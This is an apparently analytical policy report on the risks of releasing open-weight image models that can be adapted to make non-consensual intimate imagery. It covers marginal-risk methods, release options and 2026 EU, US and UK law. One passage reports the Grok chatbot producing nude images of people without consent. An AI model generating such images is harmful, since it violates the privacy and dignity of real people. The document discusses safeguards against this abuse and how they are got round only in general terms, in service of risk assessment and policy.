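If a test with known add-ons suggests a result of 1,000, but there is a 5 per cent chance of 200,000, the most likely result is still 1,000 and the expected result is 10,950. If that chance is 50 per cent, the expected result is 100,500. Tests before release can narrow this range but not remove it, so a developer should publish the range instead of one number.

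### Positions on open release

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out the best-known method for judging marginal risk. An analyst first names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

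Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models pose a "considerable" marginal risk for NCII, although people often cite marginal risk in defence of open release. They acknowledged that abusers had used Photoshop for years, and that a Telegram bot had made over 100,000 sexualised images of women with earlier technology. But open models let users fine-tune for one particular person and share the result with people who had no skill, and the safeguards were easy to get round. Much of the conclusion depends on add-ons, so an analyst who looked only at base models could have missed it.

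The method is not enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that it provides no way to weigh benefits against risks, leaves out the downsides of withholding a model, and cannot cover risks nobody has thought of.

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to collect evidence about their risks and be ready to act if the evidence changed. That approach is reasonable when a harm is still speculative. It is weaker for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), because people had already been harmed and a released model cannot be recalled if monitoring shows that it has made things worse.

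In principles published in 2024, Thorn and All Tech Is Human ask companies to release generative models only after evaluating them for child safety, and the NSPCC wants Britain to make such tests compulsory. These child-protection groups see the abuse that other models already produce as a reason to repair those models too.

Developers of open models stress what other people can do with the weights. Black Forest Labs calls open research and development the "bedrock for competition, innovation, and security in AI". It reports that its founding team contributed to three of the four most popular open-weight AI models on Hugging Face, which together have over 400 million downloads. Kapoor and colleagues add that researchers need lasting access to the same model to repeat experiments, and they lose that access when a company retires a closed model. Open weights also let users decide for themselves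 what a model should draw, rather than leaving that decision to a few companies.

ControlNet, Prompt-to-Prompt and AnimateDiff all needed access to a model's internals, so they are good evidence that openness helps innovation. But a developer who counts only the risk a release adds to that of existing open models cannot fairly credit the release with all the benefits of openness. If researchers can already do their work on FLUX.2, another open model of the same quality adds little to research.

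### The rising baseline

Critics of marginal risk object that every release looks harmless beside the last one. Suppose that ten releases in a row each raise the yearly number of abusive pictures by 10 per cent. Starting from 100,000, the total after the tenth is

$$100{,}000 \times 1.1^{10} \approx 259{,}000$$

Each of the ten developers could truthfully report a small increase, even though together they would have multiplied the harm by 2.6. Uploads of likeness models rose after FLUX.1, and any part of that rise that FLUX.1 caused is now in the baseline for the next model, even if the same company releases it.

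The objection does not show that the current baseline is wrong for a single decision. The tenth developer cannot undo the first nine releases, and refusing to publish would prevent only the last step. The problem arises when developers also subtract the harm they expect rivals to cause anyway. Suppose a model would add 200,000 abusive pictures a year, and its developer expects a rival to release an equivalent model in six months. The developer may then count only the 100,000 pictures added in those six months. If the rival reasons the same way, neither takes responsibility for the 200,000 pictures that follow every year.

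One remedy is to also compare each release with a fixed baseline, such as the models and add-ons available at the end of 2024. Regulators, or a group of developers considering a joint standard, could then see how much the whole series of releases has changed, while a developer could still use the moving baseline to see what one release changes.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds little risk if its abilities are already cheaply available elsewhere, but warns that a comparison made at release can't establish the risk after fine-tuning. It proposes predefined triggers for new evaluations. It also reserves the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones. That threshold fits image models badly. Open image editors still trail the best closed ones, but an abuser may prefer a slightly worse editor whose safeguards can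 be removed.

A safer model does not necessarily lower the total either. Let $a_i$ be how well model $i$, with its add-ons, serves a person who is looking for a tool for abuse. That person can pick the best one, and

$$\max(a_1,\dots,a_n,a_{n+1}) \ge \max(a_1,\dots,a_n)$$

whatever the new model $n+1$ is like. FLUX.2's low violation rate can reduce harm from people who try whichever popular model is at hand, but it gives a determined abuser no reason to leave a more permissive one.

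### What the Grok case says about open weights

In early 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, produced nude images of people without their consent. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) connects the European ban to the worldwide outrage that followed. xAI ran the system itself, so users did not have to download weights, install a program or find a LoRA. In a joint statement, 61 authorities said they were particularly concerned about image and video generators built into social media, according to Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI enabled nonconsensual deepfakes*.

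Keeping the weights private lets the developer check prompts, block accounts and change the model for everyone at once, but it can prevent abuse only if the developer uses these controls. Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence of similar large-scale abuse of DALL-E 2, so outcomes vary among hosted systems too.

A temporary weakness in someone else's service should count in the baseline only for as long as it is likely to last. An open model appears to add little while a popular hosted service of similar ability makes such pictures on request, but that service can be repaired in a day, after which the unrepairable copies of the open model remain. If a developer had used Grok's failures to justify publishing an equally permissive model, xAI could have fixed Grok the following week and the open model would still be available.

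Many hosted services also run on open weights. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, examined the ten most-visited websites that offer to undress people in photographs. They had more than 38 million visits in October, and at least two sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen. Visitors need no technical skill because the site's operator has done the technical work. Two sites out of ten do not show how much of this business depends on open models, but a release decision has to consider operators with thousands of customers as well as people working alone.

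### What still works once copies have spread

Developers have several choices between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| Choice | What it can do | Effect once copies have spread |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Gives time to test and repair the weights | None |
| Staged access | Lets a developer watch real use and stop | None |
| Withholding a variant | Keeps one ability or version private | Lasts until others rebuild it |
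| Licence | Forbids misuse and can require filters | Still useful against identifiable businesses |
| Separate filters | Block prompts or finished pictures | Work only where the operator runs them |
| Agreements with hosting sites | Screen and remove harmful add-ons | Make add-ons harder to find |
| Monitoring | Finds new add-ons and patterns of abuse | Guides removals and the next release |

Delay and staged access are valuable because publication is irreversible. In the invented example above, the expected addition was 40,800 abusive pictures a year. If a trial on the developer's own servers always revealed the dangerous add-on, and the developer then kept the weights private, the figure would fall to 800. If the trial revealed it only half the time, the figure would be 20,800. Withholding the weights also means losing the benefits of publication, both during the trial and in the cases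 where the weights are never published.

A short trial could catch some real add-ons. People adapted ControlNet and IP-Adapter to FLUX.1 within three weeks, so a developer that gave the weights to a few outside teams for two months would probably see early versions of both. But those teams would have to keep the weights secret, and Kapoor and colleagues give Meta's language model LLaMA as an example of how hard it is to enforce limits on who may have them. A few teams would also try fewer ideas than thousands of users would.

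Withholding a variant is most useful when the missing part takes substantial resources to rebuild. Holding back a depth version of Stable Diffusion would have gained little time, because Zhang and colleagues could add depth control with few resources. An advanced editor trained on millions of image pairs is harder to replace. Black Forest Labs made this kind of choice when it did not release FLUX 3.1 Image openly.

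After a model is published, the remaining measures depend on finding someone to act against, so they don't reach a person who works offline and shares nothing. Black Forest Labs looks for abuse in the open developer community as well as on its own service, sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models, and may ban users. A nudification site can be found because it has a web address, customers and suppliers. Mantzarlis found that such sites relied on mainstream companies, including Cloudflare and Google, and these suppliers can cut a site off even if its operator ignores the licence.

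Kapoor and colleagues similarly consider it generally infeasible to stop the spread of base models that run on a laptop or phone, but "feasible and warranted" to act against the distribution of models tailored for NCII. Hosting sites are the natural place to do that, though the approach works better for LoRAs of named people than for general face adapters. Civitai's ban also shows that files banned from one site can move to another, so agreements need to cover several sites and include a way to recognise re-uploaded files.

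Monitoring does little to contain a model that has already been released, but developers can use it to correct their estimates for the next one. A developer that predicted a 20 per cent chance of an easy-to-use tool for generating real people's likenesses can check whether one appeared, how soon, and how many people used it.

### Legal duties in late 2026

European law had mainly addressed the spread of sexual deepfakes, and the politician Michael McNamara told Euronews (2026) that lawmakers saw a gap. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) filled it by adding a ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may put an AI system on the EU market if its intended purpose is to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) or child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The NCII ban covers realistic pictures, video and audio of identifiable people.

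A provider (the company or person that supplies a system) can also break the law without intending such use. The ban applies if NCII or CSAM is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system "without requiring significant technical modification", and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it and to correct misuse. Possible measures include filtering the training data, safety training, and filters on prompts and outputs. What counts as reasonable correction depends partly on how the provider released the system, and the regulation gives open-source releases as an example. The AI Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not apply to the ban, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

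How the ban applies to add-ons depends largely on the meaning of "significant technical modification", which the regulation does not define. Training a LoRA takes hours and some skill, while loading a finished one takes a few clicks. If loading a file does not count as a significant modification, the developer of a base model may have to allow for add-ons that are already popular. If it does, the developer's duty may cover little beyond the model as released. The ban also refers to AI systems, and a LoRA file without a base model or a program to run it is not obviously a system. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

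In *Addition to the AI Act*, written for the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) had called for strict and regularly tested safeguards, but proposed that anyone who removes them should be liable in place of the original developer. The final text partly follows this by excluding outcomes that require significant modification, though it does not state the transfer of liability as plainly as they wanted.

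Someone who fine-tunes a model to make NCII and offers it as a service falls under the ban because of the service's purpose. The AI Act's requirements for ordinary add-ons are much lighter. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, someone who modifies a model generally counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. ControlNets and LoRAs use far less. A company that turns another company's system into a "high-risk" one, a legal category with extra duties, becomes its provider. The original provider must then give the new provider information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out that change.

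The EU's AI Act places no obligations on individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Making NCII at home is therefore mainly a matter for criminal law, which the Act leaves in place.

On the first day of the ban, the European Commission used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudification apps from spreading. It did not ask Hugging Face or Civitai, where people share the models themselves.

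Breaking the AI Act's new ban can cost a large company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, while small companies face the lower figure (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €140,000. Enforcement has barely begun, and on 2 December Mantzarlis could still open nine of the ten nudification sites in Germany and Italy. When tested with a photorealistic picture of an invented person, none of the ten rejected it because of its content, and eight began undressing it without payment. The sites mostly ask users to tick a box confirming consent, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether they would have stopped a picture of a real person.

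The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish NCII, including AI-generated images, and requires online platforms to remove it within 48 hours of a valid request. The act places no duty on developers of image models. Voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (second draft, January 2025), advises developers to assess likely misuse before deploying a model and to consider how publishing the weights limits their later options.

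In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further by making it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Once in force, the new CSAM offence covering tools made or adapted for abuse will also apply to add-ons. The communications regulator, Ofcom, has decided to recommend that certain platforms use hash matching, which turns known images into digital identifiers and looks for them in new uploads, according to Digital Watch's *UK regulator updates online safety guidance on AI-generated intimate imagery*. Hash matching can keep a known picture of a victim from being reposted, but it cannot recognise a newly generated one.
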